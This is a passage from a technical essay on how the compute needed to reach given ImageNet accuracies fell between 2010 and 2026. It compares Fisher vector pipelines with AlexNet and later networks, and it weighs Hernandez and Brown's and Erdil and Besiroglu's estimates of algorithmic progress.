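| Fisher vectors, 2013 | Final classifiers | 76.4% | not published |
| Deep Fisher network, 2013 | Scoring between layers, final classifiers | 79.2% | roughly 0.5–1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet, one crop | All eight layers | 81.7% | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
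| AlexNet, ten crops | All eight layers | 83.0% | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |

The extra layer closed about half the gap to AlexNet's single-crop accuracy. Training took about a day on a 200-core cluster. The FLOP range assumes 17% utilisation and allows for the faster processor cores that came on sale around 2012. The reported training time may cover only the SIFT half of the system. If so, the total compute would be roughly double, but still around half of AlexNet's or less.

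So a mostly hand-designed system came within 2.5 points of AlexNet for less compute, and without the random crops and colour shifts used to train AlexNet. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that designed features needed hundreds of times AlexNet's compute to approach its accuracy. But stacking layers is more than Hernandez and Brown's "some tuning", and the idea came from neural networks. The result is better evidence of the quality of the SIFT and colour descriptors, which together were evidently good enough for 79% (SIFT alone gave 73.7%), than of what the 2011 pipeline could have done with a larger budget.

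The two approaches also made different mistakes. Simonyan and colleagues trained their own copy of AlexNet, which scored 83.2%. Combining its probabilities with those of the Fisher network raised the score to 85.6%.

### Later systems with designed or local features

Fisher vectors kept improving on smaller benchmarks, even though convolutional networks were already well ahead. Vedaldi's slides, *Image representations for large-scale visual recognition*, include a 2014 comparison by Chatfield and colleagues in which the 2011 Fisher vector scored 61.7% on PASCAL VOC 2007 and an updated version scored 68.0%. Part of the improvement came from averaging over cropped and mirrored copies of each image, a technique borrowed from neural networks. This raised the score from 64.4% to about 67%, but only when it was applied to the test images as well. Recording patch positions instead of regions made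 the vectors about one-seventh as long and changed the score by less than 0.2 points.

A convolutional network scored 80.1% in the same comparison, or 82.4% after further training on PASCAL images. The group matched many details of the systems, but the network had first been trained on about a million labeled ImageNet photographs. A Fisher vector has no stage before the final classifier that could have used those labels. The slides don't report training FLOP, so the network's 12-point lead can't be converted into a compute-equivalent gain.

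Other researchers kept part of the old pipeline and let training adjust the rest. *Deep Fisher Kernels* improved accuracy by learning the clusters together with the classifier. In *Fisher Vectors Meet Neural Networks*, Perronnin and Larlus (2015) kept the Fisher vector as the unsupervised first stage and replaced the linear classifiers with several fully connected layers trained by backpropagation, which adjusts every layer of a neural network. They found this clearly more accurate than standard Fisher vector systems, without the heavy computation of a convolutional network. Perronnin was one of the Fisher vector method's main developers and had co-written the 2011 system.

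Designed features can also replace a network's first layers. The scattering transform filters an image with wave patterns of fixed widths and angles, keeps the strength of each response, and then filters those strengths. In *Scaling the Scattering Transform*, Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko (2017) fed its output to a few learned layers that took input only from small windows of the image, and matched AlexNet's accuracy on the 2012 ImageNet data. AlexNet therefore did not need to learn its stripe filters to reach that accuracy, as long as its later layers could learn.

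Brendel and Bethge (2019) did the reverse with BagNets, which keep the old pipeline's structure but learn the features. A BagNet scores each small patch separately for all 1,000 categories and averages the scores, ignoring where the patches lie. With patches of 17 × 17 pixels it matched AlexNet's accuracy, and with 33 × 33 it reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy. The features come from a modified 50-layer convolutional network, so BagNets are not a lower-compute alternative to deep learning. They show that small patches contain enough information to match AlexNet's accuracy even when their positions are ignored. A 17-pixel patch covers about the same share of a BagNet's 224-pixel input as a 24-pixel patch does of XRCE's downsized photographs. If Fisher vectors levelled off below 83%, the cause was more likely the way they described each patch than the size of the patches or the loss of their positions.

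### Whether the gain was infinite

If no amount of compute could have brought Fisher vectors to 83.0% accuracy, the gain at that accuracy has no finite value. How much a forecaster can conclude from this depends on whether researchers proved that limit, observed it, or never looked for it.

The strongest basis for saying that more compute would not have been enough would be a proof that Fisher vectors cannot exceed some accuracy below AlexNet's. It is easy to prove that a particular design cannot distinguish some pairs of images. For example, two photographs made of the same patches in a different order have the same single-region Fisher vector. But that proof does not apply to vectors that record positions, and it does not establish a limit on accuracy for real photographs. None of the work on Fisher vectors described here proves such a limit. If one were proved, forecasters predicting when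 accuracy would pass it could ignore growth in compute for that method and consider only when a different method might arrive.

The proof would also have to specify the amount of data. With unlimited labelled photographs, a program that looks up the most similar ones would in theory approach the best accuracy the images allow. This is close to brute force, and the gain over it is finite but extremely large. With the contest's 1.2 million photographs, Sánchez and colleagues got 47.0% top-5 accuracy by looking up neighbours, compared with 73.3% from linear classifiers on the same vectors. Making the vectors 16 times longer had raised the lookup's accuracy by only about three percentage points.

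An observed plateau can only put a lower bound on the gain. If XRCE had spent 4.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, ten times AlexNet's compute, on a well-tuned Fisher vector system and still fallen short of 83.0%, the gain would have to be above 10, whatever happened at larger budgets. The actual runs were far too small to support such a bound. Even the highest main estimate for NEC-UIUC's less efficient system, 2.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, is below AlexNet's compute. The published runs therefore don't establish that the gain at AlexNet's accuracy was above 1 in 2012, let alone infinite.

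The comparison is clearer by 2019, when convolutional networks could reach Hernandez and Brown's reference accuracy of 79.1% with 1/44 of AlexNet's compute. That is 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about what XRCE had used to reach 74.3%. Convolutional networks were therefore ahead by nearly five points at about the same compute, though on slightly different categories. Part of the efficiency advantage that people credit to the 2012 shift may have come from improvements made after 2012.

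Researchers seem to have abandoned hand-engineered features before the method reached its limit. Accuracy from ordinary Fisher vectors was still rising slowly in 2013, but a much larger run would have faced practical obstacles. Using AlexNet's compute for 40 times as many clusters would have produced vectors of 21 million numbers per channel. Even compressed 64-fold, the training set would have taken up about 1.7 terabytes per channel, far more than a server with 48 gigabytes of memory could hold in memory at once. Meanwhile, two graphics cards could train a more accurate network in under a week.

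When researchers abandon a method, a forecaster can learn where they expected a better return on their next run, but not how far the old method could have gone. Someone who predicted in 2011 that Fisher vectors would stay near 75% would have been nearly right about the published results, even if the method could have reached 83% with ten times the compute. Those results don't show how much more compute the method would have needed to match AlexNet, and using an infinite value in a calculation would treat the absence of an experiment as a result.

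## The 44-fold fall in the cost of AlexNet's accuracy, 2012 to 2019, and since

After 2012, researchers published many networks that matched AlexNet's accuracy with less compute, though nobody trained a Fisher vector system large enough to match it. Hernandez and Brown compared fifteen later networks with AlexNet, and their measurements also help date when networks began to need less compute than the Fisher vector pipeline.

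### Fifteen networks and one target

Hernandez and Brown mostly used public re-implementations of well-known networks with the suggested settings, which allowed up to 90 passes through the training images. They first trained a copy of AlexNet, which scored about 79.1% top-5 accuracy on the validation images using only the central crop of each image, and they made that score the target. The original network had scored 81.8% with ten crops.

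For each of the other networks, they found the first pass after which it was at least as accurate as AlexNet, and counted operations only up to that pass. For a network that would eventually reach 93%, the count therefore covers only the early part of its training.

The table below lists only the networks that set a record for low compute. The published counts treat a multiply-add as one operation, so the last column doubles them to match the other FLOP figures here.

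| Network | Date | Passes to target | Gain from fewer passes | Gain from fewer FLOP per pass | Total gain | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ |
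| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ |

AlexNet's total is 13% higher than the earlier figure of 4.7 × 10¹⁷ because this copy does slightly more arithmetic per image and the count uses 1.28 million images instead of 1.2 million.

The networks saved compute in different ways. GoogLeNet needed 2.6 times as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet but reached the target in 8 passes instead of 90. ShuffleNet needed 24 passes, each with less than a fifth of AlexNet's arithmetic.

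Some newer networks, including VGG-11 and a widened version of ResNet-50, took more compute than AlexNet to reach its accuracy. The standard ResNet-50, one of the most widely used networks of the period, reduced the compute by a factor of only 2.2. The 44-fold reduction is for the network that needed the least compute to reach that accuracy.

A 44-fold fall in 84 months means the required compute halved about five and a half times (44 is 2 to the power of 5.46), or once every 15.4 months. A straight line fitted to all six records on a logarithmic scale gives 15.8 months, which rounds to the published figure of 16 months. Moore's law for computer chips, usually stated as a doubling every two years, gives a factor of 11 over the same seven years.

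Progress was much less regular than a doubling time suggests. GoogLeNet brought a 4.3-fold gain 27 months after AlexNet. The next record, MobileNet, took another 31 months, and ShuffleNet followed 11 weeks later.

### Where the savings came from

Hernandez and Brown attribute the fall to five developments. Their estimates of each one's share are rough because they ran only a few experiments and relied largely on what the networks' designers reported.

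Batch normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network on a steady scale during training. For each feature, it subtracts the mean of the values in the current batch of images, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. Without it, every adjustment to an early layer changes the range of numbers that later layers receive, so training has to proceed in small steps. The method's inventors reported matching an earlier network's accuracy with a fourteenth of the operations. When Hernandez and Brown removed batch normalisation from a ShuffleNet, the network did not learn, though they suspected that more careful starting weights would have helped.

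Residual connections add a block's input x to its output F(x). During the backward pass, the error signal travels through the addition unchanged, so it reaches the early layers without fading. ShuffleNet and EfficientNet both use these connections.

Sparser convolutions leave out most of the multiplications in a layer. In a layer with 256 input features, 256 output features and 3 × 3 filters, an ordinary convolution needs 9 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 multiply-adds at each position. MobileNet first filters each feature separately, which takes 9 × 256 multiply-adds, and then mixes the features at each position, which takes 256 × 256. The total is 67,840, or 8.7 times fewer. Most of these are in the mixing step, so ShuffleNet divides the features into groups, mixes only within each group, and then shuffles the features so that the next layer combines features from different groups.

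Hernandez and Brown credit sparsity with at least the 4.3-fold gain of GoogLeNet, whose designers named sparsity as their inspiration. ShuffleNet v2's gain was 25-fold, which leaves a factor of 5.8 for batch normalisation and residual connections. This split is doubtful because GoogLeNet's gain over AlexNet came entirely from needing fewer passes through the training images, not from doing less arithmetic per image.

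The fourth development was matching a network's size to the target. ResNet-50 is larger than 79.1% accuracy requires. Hernandez and Brown reduced its depth by a factor of 1.4, its width by 1.2 and the resolution of its input images by 1.3, which halved the compute needed to reach the target. The changes cut the arithmetic per image by a factor of about 3.4, so the smaller network must have needed about 1.6 times as many training passes.

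The last was architecture search, in which a program tries many designs and keeps the best. EfficientNet, designed with its help, needed 1.8 times less compute than ShuffleNet v2.

### How firm the factor of 44 is

The 44-fold figure depends on how long the Toronto team trained AlexNet. The network reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and the remaining 28 passes added 0.3 points. If the team had stopped after 62, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold gain and, over the same period, a doubling time of about 17 months.

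The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, had a larger effect. With the standard schedule, many networks reached the target at exactly the 31st pass, just after the program cut the learning rate tenfold. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cuts with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet. This change often raised the measured gain by a factor of 2 to 4. Without it, ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold gain might have been only 6- to 12-fold. A better schedule is an improvement in method, so it should count toward the total, but it required no extra resources to adopt, and AlexNet might have gained from it too.

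EfficientNet's designers ran a special test to get its figure. Training often starts with a warm-up, during which the learning rate climbs from near zero. The designers shortened the warm-up from five passes to one. The network reached the target in its fourth pass, when the usual warm-up would still have been under way. The figure is also coarse because it counts only whole passes. If EfficientNet reached the target early in its fourth pass, the gain was closer to 59-fold than 44-fold.

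The count covers only the final training run, not the search for the design. Hernandez and Brown did not estimate how much compute the search used. Each EfficientNet run uses about 10¹⁶ fewer FLOP than a ShuffleNet v2 run, so it would take 1,000 runs to make up for a search that used 10¹⁹ FLOP, for example.

Other omissions make the gain look too small. Only AlexNet's designers had tuned their network for this level of accuracy, and the copy of AlexNet probably started from better initial weights than the original. The factor of 44 also excludes gains from lower-precision arithmetic and better use of the chips. A fall of more than tenfold seems well supported, but the exact number depends on choices that could easily have been different.

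Savings in FLOP also overstate the savings in energy, because the sparser convolutions use chips poorly. Cortes, Juiz and Bermejo (2026), in *Energy Variation in Training Modern Computer Vision Architectures*, trained seven networks for 40 passes on 10,000 ImageNet pictures, using two P100 graphics cards. Two of the networks needed almost the same number of FLOP per image, but one used 3.1 times as much energy. It filters each feature separately, as MobileNet does, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. EfficientNet-b0 used about six times as much energy per FLOP as the thriftier of those two. (Part of that may be overhead that weighs more heavily on small networks.)

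### The same measurement at ResNet-50's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown repeated the comparison at 92.9% top-5 accuracy, the level of ResNet-50. EfficientNet-b1, a slightly larger relative of b0, reached that level in 71 passes. They report a tenfold gain and a doubling time of 17 months, close to the doubling time at AlexNet's accuracy.

OpenAI lists 17 units of compute for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1, a ratio of 23, but states a gain of 10. The 0.75 seems to leave out the factor of 3 for the forward and backward passes, and restoring it lowers the ratio to 7.6. A direct count gives a ratio of 8.6, since ResNet-50 makes 90 passes over the training data at 3.86 billion multiply-adds per image, and EfficientNet-b1 makes 71 at 0.57 billion, going by the size that Cortes and colleagues list. The true gain is therefore probably between 7 and 10.

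The doubling time is less certain than the gain, because OpenAI dates ResNet-50 to January 2015 but the ResNet paper came out that December. With the later date and an 8.6-fold gain, the doubling time is about 13 months.

Better training recipes account for much of this kind of gain, even when the network stays the same. Lambda's *Reproduce Fast.ai/DIUx imagenet18 with a Titan RTX server* records each pass of a ResNet-50 run that reached 93.0% after 27. The first 13 passes used 128 × 128 images, the next 12 used 224 × 224, and the last two used 288 × 288. Since the work per image grows with the number of pixels, the run took about as much arithmetic as 20 passes at the standard 224 × 224. The usual 90 passes take 4.6 times as much. By this count, EfficientNet-b1 improved on a well-trained ResNet-50 by only a factor of about two.

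### When networks became cheaper than Fisher vectors

By May 2019, EfficientNet-b0 could reach 79.1% accuracy with roughly the same compute as Sánchez and Perronnin's 2011 Fisher vector system, which used 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

At the old pipeline's accuracy of 74.3%, the crossover came somewhat earlier, because a network reaches 74.3% on its way to 79.1%. In Lambda's record, the ResNet-50 reached 74.3% during its 11th training pass and 79.1% during its 12th, so stopping at 74.3% would have saved only about 8% of the compute. EfficientNet-b0 needed only four passes, and stopping one pass earlier would have saved 25%. With other schedules, the saving might be as much as half.

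If the saving was half, ShuffleNet v2 would have matched the Fisher vector system in June 2018. If it was smaller, EfficientNet-b0 was the first to match it, in May 2019. The main estimate therefore puts the crossover in 2018 or 2019, six or seven years after AlexNet.

The estimate for the old pipeline is much less certain than those for the networks. If the Fisher vector system took 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, the upper limit, the first ShuffleNet may have matched it in July 2017. If it took 0.4 × 10¹⁶, even EfficientNet needed more compute, and a network would have matched the old system around 2020 or 2021 if the 16-month trend continued. The two tests also differ slightly. AlexNet scored 1.2 points lower on the 2012 validation images than on the 2010 test, so the comparison is a little unfair to the networks.

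Neural networks overtook the older methods sooner if the comparison is with the 2010 contest winner, NEC-UIUC, which used 0.9 to 2.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach 71.8% accuracy. GoogLeNet reached 79.1% with compute in that range in 2014, and MobileNet used clearly less in 2017.

For at least five years after 2012, the measured networks probably took more arithmetic to reach 74% accuracy than the best hand-engineered system had. GoogLeNet, which needed the least compute of these networks until 2017, took 11 times as much as that system to reach its target. If reaching 74.3% took only half of GoogLeNet's compute, it would still have needed five or six times as much. The networks were nonetheless practical from the start because graphics cards made the extra arithmetic cheap. Networks could have needed less compute than the hand-engineered system sooner, since nobody designed one specifically to reach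 74% with the fewest FLOP. However, few people were still trying to reduce the compute needed for Fisher vectors.

At lower accuracies, the old pipeline may have continued to need less compute than neural networks for even longer. Its 56.1% result took about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, not counting the descriptors, while a single pass of EfficientNet-b0 through the training images takes 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Using smaller images could remove much of that difference. *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets* (2017) found that networks still label images quite well when the images are shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, a forty-ninth of the usual area.

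### Prices and training times fell much faster

Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench* ranked entrants by the time and the money they needed to train a network to 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. The contest opened in November 2017, according to *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018). DAWNBench reported that the organisers' starting entry took ten and a half days and $1,112.64 of rented computing. By the following spring, an entry on half of a large Google cluster of AI chips took 30 minutes. The teaching group fast.ai needed only one machine with eight V100 graphics cards, and described its result in *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (2018).

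The $12.60 run that Hernandez and Brown cite came in September 2018, although they date it to September 2017, before the contest opened. In March 2020, shortly before the organisers stopped taking entries, a team from Alibaba lowered the price to $7.43. That is 150 times less than the first entry and 313 times less than the $2,323 that Hernandez and Brown use as their baseline.

Most of the record holders trained ResNet-50, so better network designs explain little of this fall. A training recipe like the one Lambda reproduced cuts the FLOP needed by a factor of about five. If the first entry used the standard 90 passes and Alibaba's used such a recipe, then newer chips, lower rental prices and better use of the hardware together cut the cost by a factor of at least 30.

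Better use of the hardware alone greatly shortened training. In September 2018, fast.ai and its partners trained ResNet-50 on 128 V100s in 18 minutes and 6 seconds. Eight months later, Huawei trained the same network on 128 V100s in 2 minutes and 43 seconds.

Teams could also train faster by using more machines, though each added card contributed less speed. Alibaba's fastest run took 2 minutes and 38 seconds on 16 servers and cost $14.42, about twice as much as its cheapest run, which used one server of the same type. At the same hourly price, the single server must have taken about 22 minutes, so 16 times the hardware gave roughly 8 times the speed. According to NVIDIA, Sony trained ResNet-50 to 75% top-1 accuracy in 224 seconds on 2,100 V100s in late 2018. That comes to 131 card-hours, compared with 39 for the 18-minute run.

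Competition on training speed continued under MLPerf, an industry benchmark that DAWNBench's organisers helped to create. Its best ImageNet training time fell from 6.2 minutes in December 2018 to 47 seconds in July 2020, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). Lenovo (2024) reported a time of 13.4 minutes on one server with eight H100 GPUs. That is 1.8 GPU-hours, or about $4 to $7 if an H100 rents for $2 to $4 an hour.

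### Training runs of 2025 and 2026

The best-documented recent runs are much slower than these records because the contests have moved to other tasks. Wccftech's list of tests for MLPerf 4.1, the version after the one Lenovo used, includes object detection and language models but not ResNet-50. A year later, an MLPerf official quoted in insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) said that entrants were concentrating on generative AI, which drew some attention away from other uses.

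AlgoPerf, a benchmark of training algorithms, still includes ImageNet. Entrants may change how the program adjusts the weights, but the network and the hardware are fixed. Its results therefore isolate progress in training algorithms, and its times are not attempts at a speed record. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the first competition, which ran on eight V100s. The winning entry, Distributed Shampoo, trained a vision transformer to 77.3% top-1 accuracy in 9.3 hours, compared with 19.6 hours for the baseline. Its average advantage across eight tasks was much smaller, about 28%. Only one entry reliably trained ResNet-50 to its target of 77.4%, and it took 17 hours.

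The next round used four A100s and required each entry to use the same settings for all nine tasks. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) report that the fastest vision transformer run took 20 hours and that no entry brought ResNet-50 to 77.4% accuracy within the limit of almost 21 hours. When they lowered the target to 75.2%, the best entry needed only 2.3 hours. The last two points of accuracy took far more time than all the training before them.

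| Year | Network and accuracy | Hardware | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | First DAWNBench entry, 93% top-5 | One machine, several GPUs | 10.5 days | $1,112.64 |
| 2018 | ResNet-50, 93% top-5 | 128 V100s | 18 minutes | not given |
| 2020 | ResNet-50, 93% top-5 | 16 servers | 2 min 38 s | $14.42 |
| 2020 | ResNet-50, 93% top-5 | 1 server | about 22 minutes* | $7.43 |
| 2024 | ResNet-50, MLPerf target | 8 H100s | 13.4 minutes | about $4–7* |
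| 2025 | Vision transformer, 77.3% top-1 | 8 V100s | 9.3 hours | not given |
| 2026 | ResNet-50, 75.2% top-1 | 4 A100s | 2.3 hours | about $9–18* |

*Starred figures are estimates. The 2026 price assumes $1 to $2 per A100-hour.*

The 2.3-hour run is the fastest and cheapest of the 2025 and 2026 runs described here, and it probably cost more than Alibaba's did in 2020. Researchers with no reason to hurry spend far more. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) trained a ResNet-50 for about ten days on one H100, over 130 times the card-hours of Lenovo's run.

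These times don't show whether the FLOP needed for AlexNet's accuracy kept falling after 2019. OpenAI invited other researchers to submit better results, but its table ends with EfficientNet. If the compute had kept halving every 16 months, reaching 79.1% would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP by December 2026. Even with a single pass through the training images, that allows 60 million FLOP to process each image once, about half the amount needed for MobileNetV3-Small, the smallest network that Cortes and colleagues tested. A network that small would also have to reach 79.1% in one pass, while EfficientNet-b0 took four. Training on fewer or smaller images could reduce the compute needed, but the trend has probably slowed at this accuracy because there was so little compute left to cut.

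## Why the measured rate of progress depends on the accuracy chosen

Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold fall in compute applies to one accuracy, 79.1% top-5, which was far below that of the best networks by 2019. Estimating a rate for the whole field requires either repeating the measurement at many accuracies or fitting a formula that covers all of them. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to published results from 124 neural networks and found that the compute needed for a fixed accuracy halved every nine months, compared with Hernandez and Brown's sixteen.

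### A compute term and a data term

The formula predicts a network's top-1 accuracy P from its year, its training compute and its number of training images:

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute / 4.7 × 10¹⁷)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images / 1.28 × 10⁶)

The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. The constants inside the logarithms are AlexNet's compute and number of images. The year stands for all improvements other than more compute or more images, such as better network designs and training schedules.

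For AlexNet in 2012, the logarithms and year terms are all zero, so C is 0.889 and D is 1.783, giving an accuracy of 0.709 × 0.856 = 61%. With the same compute and images in 2022, C rises to 2.479 and D to 1.973, giving 0.923 × 0.878 = 81%. Better methods alone therefore add 20 percentage points in ten years. Nearly all of this gain comes through the compute term, which alone would have raised accuracy to 79%, compared with 62% for the data term alone.

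A year of progress adds 0.159 to C, the same as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or 2.8. The halving time, over which progress has the same effect as doubling compute, is therefore ln 2 × 0.154/0.159 = 0.67 years, or about 8 months. The published figure of 8.95 months is the average over many refits to randomly resampled data, with a 95% interval from 3.6 to 25.4 months.

By the same reasoning, each year's better methods improved accuracy as much as about 38% more training images would have. The interval for that figure runs from −47% to 134%, so there may have been no such progress. Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that most algorithmic progress saves compute rather than data, but their evidence on data is thin. In the online discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a post about the paper, one of its authors wrote that more than half of the networks had used exactly the same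 training set.

### Dividing the credit

The formula can also divide an improvement between methods, compute and data, but the shares depend on the order in which they change. For example, ResNet-50 (2015) used about 5.7 times as much compute as AlexNet on the same images. If the year changes first, the predicted accuracy rises by 8.1 points, and the extra compute then adds 3.4. If compute changes first, it adds 4.5 points, and the year then adds 7.1.

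Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over all possible orders of adding the factors. They credited 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 to better methods and 35% to compute. From AlexNet to ViT-e, a very large vision transformer, the shares were 42% for methods, 44% for compute and 15% for data. For the whole period, Epoch AI gives shares of roughly 45% for methods, 45% for compute and 10% for data. Compute therefore mattered more in the later years, when methods were still improving but budgets had grown enormously.

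### Halving times near the ceiling

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that a halving time measured at a single accuracy depends heavily on the accuracy chosen. Progress looks faster when the target is harder. An old method could have reached an easy target with somewhat more compute than a new one, but it might have needed vastly more to reach a hard target, or might never have reached it.

The halving times in the table are theirs. The other columns apply their coefficients to the contest's 1.28 million images.

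| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time (months) | FLOP needed in 2012 | FLOP needed in 2022 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 3.7 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹² | 50,000-fold |
| 70% | 7.46 | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 70,000-fold |
| 80% | 6.71 | 4.6 × 10²² | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | 260,000-fold |
| 84% | 5.35 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 8 million-fold |
| 88% | 0.67 | out of reach | out of reach | no finite value |

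Halving times are shorter at higher accuracies because the data term caps accuracy, at 85.6% in 2012 and 87.8% in 2022. Just below the cap, the compute term has to be very close to 1, where each further increase in the term multiplies the compute required. To reach 84%, the compute term had to be 0.981 in 2012 but only 0.957 in 2022. This difference reduced the required compute 260-fold, on top of the 30,000-fold saving from ten years of progress in the compute term. At 60%, far from the cap, the higher data term reduced the required compute only 1.7-fold.

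An accuracy of 88% is above the ceiling in both years, so the rounded coefficients give no halving time for it. The published 0.67 months must come from slightly different inputs. That figure is best read as a sign that the halving time approaches zero as the target accuracy nears the ceiling.

The table is weaker evidence than it appears, because all of its variation depends on the yearly improvement in the data term, which Erdil and Besiroglu could not statistically distinguish from zero. If that coefficient were zero instead of 0.019, the halving time would be 8 months at every achievable accuracy. Most of the roughly tenfold variation they describe is in the last row, and the other four halving times differ by a factor of only 1.4. Hernandez and Brown also found similar halving times at AlexNet's and ResNet-50's accuracy.

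The argument about hard targets still holds wherever an old method's accuracy plateaus, but the ImageNet data don't establish how quickly the measured rate of progress changes at accuracies below the plateau.

### Nine months or sixteen

One of the two reasons Erdil and Besiroglu give for finding a shorter halving time than Hernandez and Brown is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. But their table shows a halving time of 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, which is close to AlexNet's, so the choice of target can't explain Hernandez and Brown's figure of 16 months.

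Their other reason is that software libraries for graphics cards improved, and that all the re-implemented networks in the earlier study, including the copy of AlexNet, benefited from the new libraries. But the studies measure FLOP, and a faster library performs the same number of operations in less time. Faster libraries could affect the nine-month figure only where they estimated compute from hardware time and an assumed utilisation, and they based most estimates on network design, dataset size and number of epochs.

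The two studies also used different networks. Erdil and Besiroglu left out re-implementations because they considered the reported accuracy unreliable, and networks designed by architecture search because they expected these to scale differently. Hernandez and Brown relied mostly on re-implementations, and their last record holder, EfficientNet-b0, was designed partly by architecture search.

EfficientNet is therefore a useful test of the formula, which was fitted without it. EfficientNet-b1 used about 3.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2019 to match ResNet-50, whose top-1 accuracy is about 76%. The formula also gives 76%. At a much smaller budget it does badly. For 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in 2019 it predicts 70%, but EfficientNet-b0 had reached only AlexNet's level by then, about 57%. (That run was the beginning of a longer one, so a schedule designed for the small budget would have done better.)

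The formula implies that the compute needed for AlexNet's accuracy fell about 2,000-fold by 2019, but Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold drop. It also implies that 60% accuracy would take 7 × 10¹² FLOP by 2022. Even if training made only one pass through the contest's images, that would allow 5.5 million FLOP per image, about 1/800 of what AlexNet used per image in each pass and far less than any network described here uses.

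The likely cause is that researchers rarely publish networks trained on small budgets. The formula assumes that a year of progress multiplies the value of compute by the same factor at every budget, and there are few small-budget results to test this assumption. In the discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, the author wrote that techniques for large models often do worse than older methods when scaled down, and that few people try to make small budgets work well. So the nine-month figure mostly describes progress at the budgets people were using at the time, while the 16-month figure describes how quickly the compute needed to reach one older level of accuracy fell. The second kind of measurement is better for estimating when a given capability will become affordable to small laboratories.

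### How uncertain the nine months are

The two figures are statistically compatible, because 16 months lies within the interval of 4 to 25 months. That interval includes very different rates of progress. Over ten years, a halving time of 25 months reduces the compute needed 28-fold, nine months reduces it about 10,000-fold, and four months about a billionfold.

Erdil and Besiroglu had doubts about the interval itself. Several quite different sets of coefficients fitted the data almost equally well. In 2% to 5% of the resampled datasets, one of the alternatives fitted best, which widened the estimated errors so much that they call the standard errors unreliable. They also had to build in mild assumptions about the coefficients in advance, because about 5% of the resamples otherwise gave unrealistic values for the effect of data. Their table labels the coefficients' intervals as 95%, but the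 text calls them 90% intervals from 100 resamples.

The constant yearly rate is also an assumption. The researchers had too few networks to estimate a separate rate for each year, and most of them were late ones. They warn readers not to conclude that progress was steady.

### Running the formula back to 2010

As an illustration, the formula can be extended back to the years of the hand-engineered pipelines. It describes neural networks from 2012 onwards, so this is outside its range, and the author in the online discussion wrote that he "would not trust" it for such purposes. The FLOP figures for the pipelines are the earlier estimates.

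| System | Year | Training FLOP | Formula's top-1 accuracy | Actual top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC-UIUC | 2010 | 0.9–2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 49–53% | 52.9% |
| Sánchez and Perronnin | 2011 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 46% | 54.3% |
| AlexNet, one network | 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 61% | 62.5% |

*Illustration only. All three actual scores are from the 2010 test.*

The formula's prediction is close for NEC-UIUC but eight points too low for the Fisher vector system. By the formula, a 2011 method would have needed about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach 54.3%, roughly 14 times what Sánchez and Perronnin used. The formula also ranks the two pipelines in the wrong order.

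The match for NEC-UIUC doesn't show that pipelines and networks shared one scaling curve. The range of possible compute is wide, a slope can't be estimated from a single system, and NEC-UIUC performed well below the best hand-engineered methods. If both pipelines had matched, 2012 would have looked like an ordinary year on a continuing trend, but two systems would still have been too few to establish that trend.

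The mismatch for the Fisher vectors is somewhat more informative. The formula's predictions for networks are typically off by about three points at this accuracy, so an eight-point gap is unusual. The gap fits the earlier finding that Fisher vectors needed little compute for their accuracy, but uncertainty in the coefficients could account for most of it. If the coefficient for compute were 0.075, the bottom of its interval, and the others stayed the same, the prediction would be 52%. A higher score at one small budget also doesn't show whether Fisher vectors would have stayed ahead or levelled off at a larger one.

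Another reason for caution is that the formula, run forwards from the same budget, gives a date years too early. It projects that networks would reach 54.3% with 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP by mid-2013, but the measured networks did not match the Fisher vectors until 2018 or 2019.

### Error fell slowly as compute rose

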